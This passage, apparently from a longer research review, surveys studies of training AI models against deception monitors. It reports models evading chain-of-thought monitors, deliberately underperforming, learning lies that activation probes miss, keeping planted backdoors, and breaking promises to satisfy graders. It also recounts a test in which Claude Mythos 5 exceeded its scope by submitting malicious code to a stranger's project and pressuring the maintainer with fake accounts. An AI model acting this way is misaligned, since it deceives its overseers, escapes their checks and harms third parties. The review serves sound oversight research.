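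The reviewer also warned against focusing too much on accidents like these. Developers train some models on the outputs of earlier ones, and a new model might inherit uninformative reasoning that way. This inheritance, or the indirect effect of training on final answers, could easily matter more than a small share of transcripts with visible reasoning.

### How far models can control their reasoning

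How well a model can control its reasoning when asked is a rough guide to how readily it might produce hidden cheats for a penalty to reinforce. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a test of this control with more than 13,000 tasks. Each pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or to avoid certain words. The 13 models tested followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of cases. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the rate slightly.

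Larger models had somewhat more control over their reasoning, but control fell as models reasoned for longer and as they received more RL. One small open model lost more than 90% of its score while being trained with RL on mathematics. If that pattern had held, further training would have made it harder for models to hide anything. OpenAI found the results reassuring but called the test a proxy, because following an odd instruction about style is not the same as concealing a plan.

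Six months later, in September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which controlled its reasoning far better than the company's earlier models. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from the same month, quotes OpenAI's figures for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words). Astra followed the instruction in 60.9% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The UK AISI measured 93% for Astra and 48% for Sol in its own evaluation, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Control still weakened over longer reasoning. Astra may not have been the first model with this much control. Cheng reports that Google's earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any model current in October 2026. Nobody knew this when it was released because the test didn't exist yet.

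Astra's greater control goes along with less informative reasoning. In one of OpenAI's tests, researchers told the model to break into a decoy system. A monitor that saw only the reasoning caught every successful attack. When the researchers also told the model that such a monitor was watching, the monitor caught substantially fewer, although they had not asked the model to avoid detection. A monitor that also saw the model's actions still caught them all.

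A model's actions reveal less when the misbehaviour is deliberate underperformance. OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection. The monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions that Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. Both models were following researchers' instructions, and in OpenAI's other evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to break security and safety rules.

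OpenAI asked Astra to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while working on a software task. The problems took the model between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and a monitor that saw the full transcript always detected the hidden work. Astra therefore doesn't seem able to hide reasoning that it needs to write out, and its hidden misbehaviour may be confined to things it can do without much writing. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a task can require written reasoning that need not include anything incriminating, so Astra may be able to hide more than OpenAI suggests.

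Models can also do increasingly more without writing. The UK AISI estimated that Astra, with no written reasoning, solves half of the competition mathematics problems it rates at 30.9 minutes of difficulty, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. It cautioned that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training.

Researchers disagree about why control increased so much. Tomek Korbak of OpenAI attributed Astra's lower monitorability to a jump in intelligence rather than to direct pressure on the reasoning or changes in the model's architecture. *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for general progress alone to explain. It suggests that a small architectural change contributed, and that training data discussing how companies monitor reasoning may have too. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported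 that RL and model-generated data can both increase control, which revises the more hopeful finding about RL from March. It predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

If control over reasoning increases without any penalty on the reasoning, the increase is not a counter-adaptation to monitors, but it would still supply variation for a later penalty to act on. In the arithmetic above, missed cheats started at one for every 600 honest attempts and took seven rounds to become as common as honest attempts. If they were 36 times as common at the start, which is roughly the ratio between Astra's control score and GPT-5.5's, they would take only about three. The control score, however, measures how often a model obeys an instruction about its reasoning, not how often it hides a cheat unprompted. Poor control would delay hidden cheating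 but not prevent it, unless the model never produced a hidden cheat or such cheats usually failed. OpenAI is investigating whether it can reverse the increase in future models, and is also studying monitors that read activations instead of words.

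## Training with a lie detector that reads activations

A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning fails when the model stops writing down what it is about to do. A probe reads activations instead, so it can flag a lie that the reasoning never mentions. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, used such a probe to penalise lies during training. Some of their models became more honest, while others lied in nearly every answer. The outcome depended mainly on how many lies the probe caught, how freely the model could try out its own answers, and how strong the KL penalty was, which grows as the model moves away from a reference model.

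### Rewards that favour an undetected lie

Cundy and Gleave, of the research organisation FAR.AI, built a set of about 65,000 examples with the help of language models. Each example contains background information and a question for an AI assistant, followed by a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The truthful answer describes the incident and the deceptive one denies it. An answer is classed as deceptive only if it contradicts the information in the prompt, so mistakes about the outside world don't count.

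The detector was a linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. The researchers trained it on 5% of the examples, with labels representing the work of careful, expensive labellers. For most of the rest, they simulated cheap labellers who couldn't recognise lies and preferred them to the truth. If the probe flagged an answer, a careful labeller checked it and marked down any lie. An undetected lie received a reward of 2, a truthful answer 1 and a detected lie −1.

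Under these rewards, a model does best by telling only lies that the probe misses. Cundy and Gleave expected developers to adopt something like this arrangement to reduce the need for careful labelling. They didn't recommend it as ideal, but wanted to know when it would go wrong.

The rewards entered training as preferences between the two answers in each pair. The simulated labeller preferred the lie with probability

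e^(reward for lie) / [e^(reward for lie) + e^(reward for truth)]

which comes to 73% for an undetected lie and 12% for a detected one. (Cundy and Gleave give 5% for a detected lie, but that doesn't follow from their formula.)

The researchers varied the detection rate by changing the score at which the probe flagged an answer. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, the probe caught about 68% of lies, and at 1% it caught about 91%. Catching more than 99% meant wrongly flagging over 10% of truthful answers. In the main experiment, a false alarm only wasted a careful labeller's time. In a variant, any flagged answer got the low reward without a check, which would save 48,600 checks in a typical set-up. This variant still produced mostly honest models at detection rates of 80–90%. Above 90%, however, lying increased again in early results, possibly because many truthful answers now got the low reward.

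### Learning from fixed answers or from new ones

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the fixed pairs, making the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, and the model writes no answers of its own. GRPO trains the model on answers it writes itself, in this case eight to each prompt. Nobody had labelled these answers, so the researchers first trained a reward model, another version of Llama that predicts from an answer's text how well the labellers would have liked it. The probe therefore influenced GRPO training only indirectly, through the reward model.

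Llama lied in 93% of its answers after GRPO with a detection rate of 57%, but in only 8% after GRPO with a detection rate of 95%. It lied in 15% after DPO with a detection rate of 82%. Before any of this training, it had lied in 22% of its answers, often because the prompt said that someone was forcing the assistant to lie, so the last two training runs made it more honest. All these rates are approximate because GPT-4o judged which answers were lies, and it agreed with human labels 91% of the time.

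The three models had different detection rates, so comparing them doesn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the probe, but a wider set of runs does. Under GRPO, lying jumped to over 85% once the detection rate fell below a threshold somewhere between 60% and 75% (Cundy and Gleave give slightly different thresholds in different places). Under DPO, lying increased only gradually as detection got worse, and stayed below 25% at realistic detection rates.

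The jump under GRPO is surprising at first, because lying didn't pay on average. A lie that the probe catches with probability *d* earns

2(1 − *d*) − *d* = 2 − 3*d*

A lie earns more on average than the truth, which earns 1, only if *d* is below 1/3. At a detection rate of 57%, the average lie earns 0.29, so a model that couldn't separate detectable lies from the others should have given up lying. But 57% is an average over the lies in the data set, and GRPO let the model shift to different lies. Among eight answers to one question, a lie that the reward model happened to rate as acceptable would score highest, and training would make answers like it more common.

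DPO gives the model much less feedback. It trains the model on one lie and one truth per question and never scores variations on them. At a detection rate of 82%, a model that lied as often as the labels favoured lies would lie about 23% of the time, fairly close to the 15% that Cundy and Gleave observed. They conclude that DPO may be largely unable to tailor answers to the detector. DPO therefore supplies little of the variation that the argument from biology requires.

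A high detection rate helps because fewer lies are rewarded and because the reward model has fewer examples from which to learn what those lies have in common. A better reward model weakens the second effect. When Cundy and Gleave used a reward model that learned more from the same data, models went from mostly deceptive to mostly honest at a detection rate of around 75% instead of around 60%. A detection rate high enough for one model may therefore be too low for a more capable successor.

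Probes may improve with scale too. The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen truth, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. AUROC rose from 0.981 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to 0.995 for one with 70 billion. Cundy and Gleave ran the full training only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and found no clear trend with size, so it is still unknown whether better probes would outweigh better evasion as models grow.

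### How the KL penalty kept models honest

Developers usually add a KL penalty to stop a model's writing from degenerating during RL. The penalty reduces the reward by β times the model's distance from a reference model, so a larger β holds the model closer to where it started. In this experiment, the reference was a version of Llama that had learned to imitate the preferred answers and still rarely lied, so staying close to it also kept the model fairly honest.

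At a detection rate of about 68%, lying under GRPO fell towards zero as β increased, but when β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were lies that the probe missed. At a detection rate of about 91%, changing β made much less difference. Under DPO, changing β made no significant difference, and lying stayed below 10% even when β was very small.

The penalty preserves the reference model's behaviour, so it can't make a dishonest model honest. It may also be hard to keep strong. At the smallest values of β, the GRPO answers became repetitive and unnatural, which a developer might notice, but Cundy and Gleave point out that training for reasoning models uses ever lower values.

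### A worked example

Invented numbers can illustrate the effect of β. Suppose that 90% of a model's answers are initially true, 9% are clumsy lies that the probe catches 90% of the time, and 1% are subtle lies that it catches 10% of the time. With the rewards above, a true answer earns 1, a clumsy lie earns −0.7 on average, and a subtle lie earns 1.7 on average. Without the probe, every lie earns 2.

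If training finds the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty, the final share of each kind of answer is proportional to

starting share × e^(reward/β)

This gives the following shares:

| | Truth | Clumsy lies | Subtle lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| β = 0.5, no probe | 54.9% | 40.6% | 4.5% |
| β = 0.5, with probe | 95.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% |
| β = 0.1, no probe | 0.04% | 90.0% | 10.0% |
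| β = 0.1, with probe | 7.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% |

At β = 0.5, the probe cuts lying from 45% to 4.6%. Subtle lies make up 93% of the lies that remain, but they are slightly less common than they would have been without the probe (4.3% rather than 4.5%). The remaining lies are subtler on average only because the penalty removed mostly blatant ones. Someone who compared the model before and after training would see subtle lies increase from 1% to 4.3% and might wrongly blame the penalty.

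At β = 0.1, a model that nearly always lies without the probe still lies 92% of the time with it. The probe eliminates clumsy lies, but the rate of subtle lies rises from 10% to 92%. This increase in subtle lies, the growth reading, occurs when β is below roughly 0.43. Above that, the probe reduces subtle lies.

A low β is harmful only if some lie earns more reward than the truth. If the probe caught the subtle lies 40% of the time, their reward would be 0.8, and their final share would be 0.7% at β = 0.5 and 0.15% at β = 0.1. The weaker KL penalty would then make the model more honest, because training could move it further towards the truth. This could explain why β mattered so much in the real experiment at a detection rate of 68% and so little at 91%.

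The starting shares in the illustration are invented, so its values of β don't correspond to those in the experiment. The experiment seems to be a case of growth. Even a model that always lied, but in the same ways as the examples, would get only about 43% of its answers past a probe with a detection rate of 57%, whereas the GRPO model got about 90% past. However, Cundy and Gleave's lowest detection rates were around 50%, so they had no run without a detector to compare with the GRPO run.

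### When honest answers can fail

In Cundy and Gleave's set-up, every truthful answer earned 1. On a hard task, though, honest work sometimes fails and earns nothing, which makes lying more attractive. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied this in *Honesty Is a Race*, using models that had to say whether a program was correct. A test can confirm that a program is buggy if the model supplies an input that makes it fail, but no number of tests can confirm that a program is correct. So the model received a reward of *b* for answering "correct", whether or not that was true, and *r* for answering "buggy" and supplying an input that made the program fail.

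If a fraction *p* of the model's examples work, an honest attempt on a buggy program earns *pr* on average, while the bluff always earns *b*. Bottman and Oblomkov expected the model to stay honest when *pr* is larger than *b*. They tested this in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run with *pr* above *b* ended with the model mostly bluffing.

Just below that point, honesty could still recover, because training also made the model better at honest work. On one set of logic puzzles, with *pr* at 0.95 of *b*, all four models first bluffed more and then returned to being 68–85% honest. In four control runs, honest attempts earned a random reward that had the same average at the start but did not rise as the model improved, and all four models ended up bluffing. The timing suggests that a developer should reward honest work generously at first and lower the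 reward once the model has improved, which worked in tests on the puzzles. But the reward can be too high. With *pr* at three times *b*, two models trained on code called about half of the correct programs buggy.

### Whose activations the probe reads

In the model that lied 93% of the time, nearly all answers scored below the threshold at which Cundy and Gleave's probe flagged them, but many scored far above the truthful answers in the data set. A lower threshold would have caught many of these lies but also flagged more honest answers. It would have flagged even more honest answers from the model trained with DPO, because that model's answers also had raised scores although 85% of them were true.

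These scores came from the original Llama's activations as it processed the finished answers. The probe did not read the activations of the model being trained, either when labelling the examples or in the main evaluation, so that model could lower its score only by writing different text. (An appendix plots scores from the trained models' own activations but gives no detection rates.) The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to write lies that the probe misses, but it provides little evidence about whether training would teach a model to conceal lying in its own activations.

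Reading activations from a frozen copy of the model is useful because training can't alter the copy. But the detector can catch a lie only if the copy has the relevant knowledge. In these examples, the prompt always contained the facts. If a model learned something in training and then lied about it, a detector reading the old copy might miss the lie.

A probe on the current model could use that model's knowledge, but its readings may drift simply because training has changed the model. The Price equation allows for such drift.

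### Old probes on changed models

Many probes still work fairly well after a model is trained further. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that probes trained on a base model also work on distilled models, which have learned from another model's outputs. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for the authorship of a text and found that, while the model was reading the text, they were only slightly less accurate on the finished model than on the base model. The information was harder to read at the point where the model forms its answer. In four of six model families, even probes trained on the finished model were less accurate there than probes for the base model. Neither finding concerns lying.

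Bottman and Oblomkov trained a probe before RL to tell whether the conclusion of a logic puzzle followed from the premises. They then tested it on ten models that had learned to deceive by claiming that a conclusion followed when it didn't. The probe still ranked the puzzles well (AUROC 0.92–0.99), but its scores had shifted, so its old threshold misclassified 55–98% of the puzzles in which the conclusion didn't follow. In models that stayed honest or became honest again, the old threshold was still correct 91–99.6% of the time.

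Nobody had penalised these models for what the probe read, so this was drift, not evasion. The information was still in the activations, but a developer who kept the original threshold would have missed most or nearly all of the bluffs in some models. To correct the threshold, the developer would need some new cases with known answers.

A probe can also fail because its training data doesn't separate two things it could be measuring. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling a secret number (0 or 1) to an ally and giving a rival the opposite number. The model learned to lie to the rival every time. A probe trained to read the secret number from conversations with allies gave almost perfectly reversed readings on conversations with rivals, with an AUROC of 0.006. With allies, the secret number and the expected answer are always the same, so a probe trained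 on those conversations may track either one. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached an AUROC of 1.000.

Jayabahu notes that the secret number is in the prompt, so the successful probe may simply be reading a stored copy of it. That probe also had about twice as much training data. Still, the result is a reason not to conclude from a failed probe that a model has stopped representing the truth. It may bear on an earlier finding that Jayabahu cites but doesn't claim to explain. Taufeeque and colleagues found that a probe's average AUROC on unfamiliar material fell to 0.376 in four models after ordinary RL that never used the probe.

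Retraining the probe for each new version of a model doesn't reliably solve the problem. Jayabahu gave one model 14 differently worded instructions to deceive the rival. A single frozen probe had AUROCs of 0.875–1.000 across them, while the AUROCs of probes retrained on honest conversations for each wording ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. In the most extreme case, the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the retrained one 0.080, although both had been perfect on honest conversations. A useful retraining set needs labelled lies as well as labelled truths. Cundy and Gleave point out that a developer may not have enough labelled lies when a model rarely lies.

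### Training directly against the current model's activations

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by FAR.AI's deception team, argues that in ordinary RL, probes should be harder for models to evade than monitors that read text. Models rely on their existing internal representations for many tasks, so suppressing one tends to make the model less capable. Ordinary RL also puts less pressure on activations than on outputs. The team accepts that activations can change easily when training optimises them directly.

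Researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen tested direct optimisation in *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026). At each step, the model wrote answers, and one or more probes scored its current activations. The training program then calculated how to change the model's parameters to lower the scores. This puts much stronger pressure on the model than RL does, because the calculation gives a direction for every parameter rather than just a score for the whole answer. The training also included a KL penalty.

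The team first used frozen probes to try to stop models from helping with harmful requests. The penalty from the probes fell to zero, but the models kept helping and still scored above 0.40 on a standard measure of harmfulness. The team then updated the probes after every step, so they kept learning to separate harmful from harmless answers in the current model. This time harmfulness fell substantially, with little loss of general ability.

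Updated probes also improved honesty in another model, Qwen3-14B. Its score on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts beliefs it has stated elsewhere, rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. These scores are probably a little too high, because the team used the same 100 test prompts to pick the best versions of the model and to score them. The paper compares frozen and updated probes for harmfulness but not for honesty.

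Updating the detector makes the process more like an arms race, but it led to better behaviour than a fixed detector did. One likely reason is that the probe adjusted after every small change in the model, so an evasion that worked at one step had little time to spread, whereas the Swedish chlamydia strain had several years to do so.

After training, the team fitted new linear probes, which still distinguished honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.98–0.99, almost the same as before. This counts against Mowshowitz's blanket ban on training on detection signals. But these AUROCs come from labelled examples, not from the lies the trained model still told on MASK. They show that the model still represents the distinction, but not how many of its remaining lies a probe would catch.

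The training also had side effects. Explicit refusals made up at most 1% of answers to harmful requests. Many answers instead treated the request as something innocent or were garbled. In the honesty experiment, answers stayed coherent, and honesty improved because the trained model challenged false claims or disclosed information that the original model had withheld.

### Probe scores as labels and rewards

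A developer can use a probe in training without computing gradients of its score. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had a small model write five replies to each of 10,000 abusive comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic replies, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic of the two. The share of toxic replies fell from 23% to 14% with one probe, to 15% with ten, and to 11% with a classifier that read only the text.

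Training on the probe's choices weakened later probes less than training with the text classifier did. New probes, trained after DPO, had an AUROC of 0.926 for the model trained with one probe, 0.992 for the model trained with ten, and 0.770 for the model trained with the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that the model has to preserve the features the probe reads in order to learn the probe's preferences. They ran each version only once and call the results noisy. Toxicity is also visible in the text, unlike many lies.

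In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) used probes to provide the reward in RL, with the aim of reducing hallucinations, which are false claims that a model makes up. One probe finds factual claims in the model's answer and another estimates which are false. The model can then keep, withdraw or correct a suspect claim. Two further probes grade the corrections and withdrawals, and these grades become the reward. Most hallucinations are probably mistakes and not deceptions in the sense used here, but the method could apply to either.

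The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58% in Gemma-3-12B-IT. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims. Another 35 came from inserting corrections while the model was writing, which made the rest of its answer more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The trained model made about as many factual claims as before, so it hadn't simply become vaguer. Prasad and colleagues spent about $3,800 computing rewards with the probes for the first 300 steps, and estimated that using a large model with web search instead would have cost about $344,000.

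The reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model, as the probe did in Cundy and Gleave's experiment. When the team later ran the same probes on the trained model's activations, the probes selected successful corrections about as well as before. The reward had never depended on those activations, so training did not directly reward distorting them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than fooling the probes, but think that longer training might change this. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an outside model, both supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so the evaluation could miss errors shared by both stages. The team also checked samples by hand.

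### Detection rates on unfamiliar lies

Cundy and Gleave recommend a detection rate above 90% on the kinds of lie that matter, a strong KL penalty, methods that limit exploration, and separate monitoring for evasion. Their probe could reach that rate because they tested it on the same kind of examples they had trained it on. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a general deception probe on simple factual statements and tested it on ten other data sets. Its average AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a data set where the prompt told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on one where the model was pressured to contradict facts it knew.

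Probes designed for particular types of deception did better. The average rose to 0.797 when the researchers picked the best one for each data set after seeing the results. Probes trained on examples from the test data sets reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations usually contained the information, but it was hard to find without examples of the right kind of lie.

An average detection rate can hide this weakness. Suppose a probe catches 95% of familiar lies and 20% of an unfamiliar kind. If familiar lies make up 95% of the lies in the developer's test set, the measured detection rate is about 91%, just above Cundy and Gleave's recommended level. But under their rewards, an unfamiliar lie earns 1.4 on average, more than the truth, so GRPO would tend to make such lies more common if the model ever produced one.

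## Training models not to act covertly, and how they respond to tests

Even a detector that recognises every kind of lie helps only if the model lies while someone is checking. Ofria's organisms passed his first test by not replicating when they received the numbers it supplied, and a language model has many more clues that someone is testing it. So if a developer trains a model not to deceive and then sees less deception in tests, the drop could have several causes. The model may have become less inclined to deceive in every setting. It may be as inclined to deceive as before but better at recognising tests. Or it may have learned what its graders want, and would deceive again if it came to believe that they rewarded deception.

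### A hidden behaviour that researchers planted

*Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues, showed early on that safety training can improve test results without removing bad behaviour. The researchers trained language models to act normally until a trigger appeared, and then to misbehave. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), this behaviour could survive standard safety training methods. One of those methods was adversarial training, in which developers look for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the behaviour more effectively.

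To see how this could happen, suppose the trigger is a six-word phrase, but the model sometimes also misbehaves when it reads only four or five of the words. Developers who don't know the phrase are more likely to find one of these partial matches than the full phrase. If they penalise the misbehaviour they find, the model can avoid the penalty by misbehaving only when it reads the exact phrase. It then passes their tests, although anyone who knows the phrase can still trigger the misbehaviour.

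The experiment shows that such a behaviour can be hard to remove, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces it. In the biological argument, hidden variants must arise before a penalty can favour them, whereas here the researchers supplied both the misbehaviour and the cue for hiding it. A tendency that arose by itself might depend on vaguer cues and be easier to train away, or it might be harder to remove if it were useful in many tasks and training kept rewarding it.

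### How much a better score can hide

Later research looked at models without a planted trigger. In 2025, OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research published a study of training against scheming, which roughly means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders. They treat this as preliminary support for the worry that training may teach a model what graders reward in particular settings without changing its underlying preferences.

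Simple arithmetic shows how much recognition of tests could account for. Let *a* be the share of tests in which a model suspects that it is being tested, *u* its rate of deception when it suspects nothing, and *v* its rate when it does. Its overall rate of deception in tests is then

(1 − *a*)*u* + *av*

Suppose the model never deceives when it suspects a test, so *v* is 0. Before training, it suspects 20% of tests and deceives in 25% of the others, so it deceives in 20% of tests overall. After training, it deceives in 2%. Training may have cut *u* to 2.5% without changing how often the model suspects a test, or it may have left *u* at 25% and made the model suspect 92% of tests. If the model never suspects a test once people are using it, it will deceive in 2.5% of cases in the first scenario and 25% in the second, the same as before training.

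Test recognition may also explain only part of the fall in deception, with something else explaining the rest. If the share of tests the model suspected rose from 20% to 60%, recognition alone would reduce deception from 20% to 10%.

Researchers can estimate *a* by counting how often the model mentions a test in its chain of thought, but a model may suspect a test without writing so. The tests it recognises may also differ from the others, for example by being cruder traps. Changing the model's suspicions and measuring how its behaviour changes therefore gives better evidence than counting mentions.

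Learning what graders want needs a different experiment, because such a model responds to what it thinks will score well. It may behave well in a test it hasn't recognised, simply because it assumes that someone grades everything. The explanations make different predictions about a model that has started to behave well in tests:

| Change to the model's beliefs | Better values | Better recognition of tests | Learning what graders want |
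|---|---|---|---|
| It no longer suspects a test | Deception stays rare | Deception returns | Deception returns if the model also stops expecting a grade |
| It believes that graders reward deception | Deception stays rare | Deception stays rare in tests if good behaviour there is a fixed habit | Deception returns, even in tests |

### Changing what o3 believed about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, ran an experiment of the kind in the table's last row. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The model may value approval for its own sake or use it to protect another aim, for example by avoiding retraining. A reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one produce the same outputs as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the researchers had to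 create conflicts between what the grader rewards and what the developer wants.

Capable models can recognise a test when the prompt states the conflict between what graders and users want. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that choice. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a similar contrast as a test and wrote its code in the users' preferred style. The researchers therefore taught the model these preferences through training. They generated thousands of articles, memos, transcripts and other documents about a fictional world, and trained the model to predict their text. The documents described what graders and others preferred, but not how AI models behaved, because the model might have imitated that behaviour.

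It wasn't enough to teach the model what the grader liked. In early trials, models assumed that other people wanted the same thing, so a change in behaviour could have been an attempt to please anyone. Højmark and colleagues fixed this by training two copies of each model on opposite worlds. In one world, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. In the other, the preferences are reversed. The measure is then

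gap = *R*(grader wants double, leadership wants single) − *R*(grader wants single, leadership wants double)

where *R* is the share of programs that use double quotation marks. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap and one that follows the leadership has a negative gap. A model that sticks to its own preference has a gap of zero, but so does a model that never absorbed the documents.

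To check the method, the team trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership, and tested whether the gaps showed whom each version was trained to please. They mostly did, except that the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over users in three of four sets of coding tasks. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, so a positive gap in a single model is weaker evidence than a gap that grows during training.

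The team then took four checkpoints (saved copies) from an RL run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each, one for each combination of three coding-style features, six pairings of grader, users, leadership and European law, and two directions of conflict. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. Better learning of the documents is unlikely to explain this on its own, because it should have widened the other gaps too. But the growth was uneven, and the evidence for it was mixed on two of the four main sets of tasks.

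In one test of honesty, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, and can then complete its coding assignment only by breaking the promise. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and the other copy learned the reverse. The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For the early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 68 in the late checkpoint and about 2 in the early one.

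Learning what graders want best explains the difference between the 9% and the 87%. In one transcript, the model worked out that the unit tests would fail if it honestly gave up, then made the promise and broke it. The 87% rules out crediting the late checkpoint with better values, as a developer who saw only the 9% might. Loyalty to the developer doesn't explain the 9% either, since in that copy's documents the leadership wanted the task finished. Recognising tests doesn't explain the difference by itself, because both copies faced the same task and nothing in their training should have made one much more suspicious than the other. The same pattern appeared in a task that tempts the model to falsify figures in a report.

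However, the documents had side effects. Before this retraining, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did when it believed the grader wanted the task finished. In the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, probably because they mentioned honesty so often. The difference between the copies is therefore more informative than either copy's rate alone.

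Simpler measures would not have shown the change. In tests targeting reward-seeking, the o3 checkpoints wrote about their grader in 30–32% of transcripts and took an action aimed at it in 39–42%. An early and a late checkpoint therefore looked much alike. They differed clearly only when the researchers changed what the models believed.

Rewarding one kind of cheating can affect a model's behaviour more widely. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to hack its rewards. On a neutral question of coding style, its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The same kind of training raised Kimi K2.5's gap only from 2 points to 15.

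The o3 run had no safety training, so none of this shows what happens when developers penalise deception, but it suggests how a penalty might fail. A reward-seeking model could treat each penalty as information about what graders notice, and change its behaviour only where it expects them to look. The team's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* lists as its first problem whether reward-seeking models really are harder to align. According to the list, the case for expecting difficulty is strongest for models that please their overseers now in order to achieve something else later.

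### No such effect in Olmo 3

The finding may not hold for RL in general. The blogger vigji tried the method on Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (December 2026) and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards, in which a program can check the answers. The attempt was a course project, but vigji published the code, the documents and every test output, so other researchers can look for mistakes, which nobody outside OpenAI can do with the o3 checkpoints.

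The models had different training histories. Højmark and colleagues followed one run that trained o3 for capability, whereas Olmo 3 learned from example answers and then went through DPO before this kind of RL. Olmo's RL was probably also shorter and covered fewer kinds of task. If following the grader helps mainly when a model faces many differently graded tasks, a short, narrow run might never reward that behaviour enough for it to spread.

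The retraining also differed, as vigji used adapters (small sets of added parameters), whereas Højmark and colleagues retrained all of o3's parameters. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Højmark and colleagues used adapters for gpt-oss-120b and still found large gaps. A more serious possibility is that Olmo didn't recall the documents while working, as happened in some of the original tasks. Applying the method to a version of Olmo deliberately trained to please graders would help test this. If it found a large gap in that version and none in the ordinary one, better recall of the documents would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

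Other research on Olmo suggests that noticing tests and serving graders can develop separately. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* measured how often the model wrote that someone might be evaluating it. The rate was only about 1% during the initial training on text. It rose substantially when the model learned from example answers, fell sharply during DPO, and rose again during RL. The 32-billion-parameter reasoning versions of Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1 differ only in three further weeks of RL, which roughly doubled the rate.

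So RL seems to have made Olmo more inclined to mention tests, but vigji found no sign that it made the model more inclined to side with graders. The comparison is loose, since the studies used different tests. The drop during DPO could mean that the model noticed fewer tests, or only that it mentioned fewer of them.

### Why newer Claude models attacked less

In July 2026, the UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 by having it retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the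 maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges to find out whether this was an isolated case. Each challenge had a permitted target, and each run began with a summary of earlier failed attempts, so the model had a reason to look for another way in. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason in its chain of thought.

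| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
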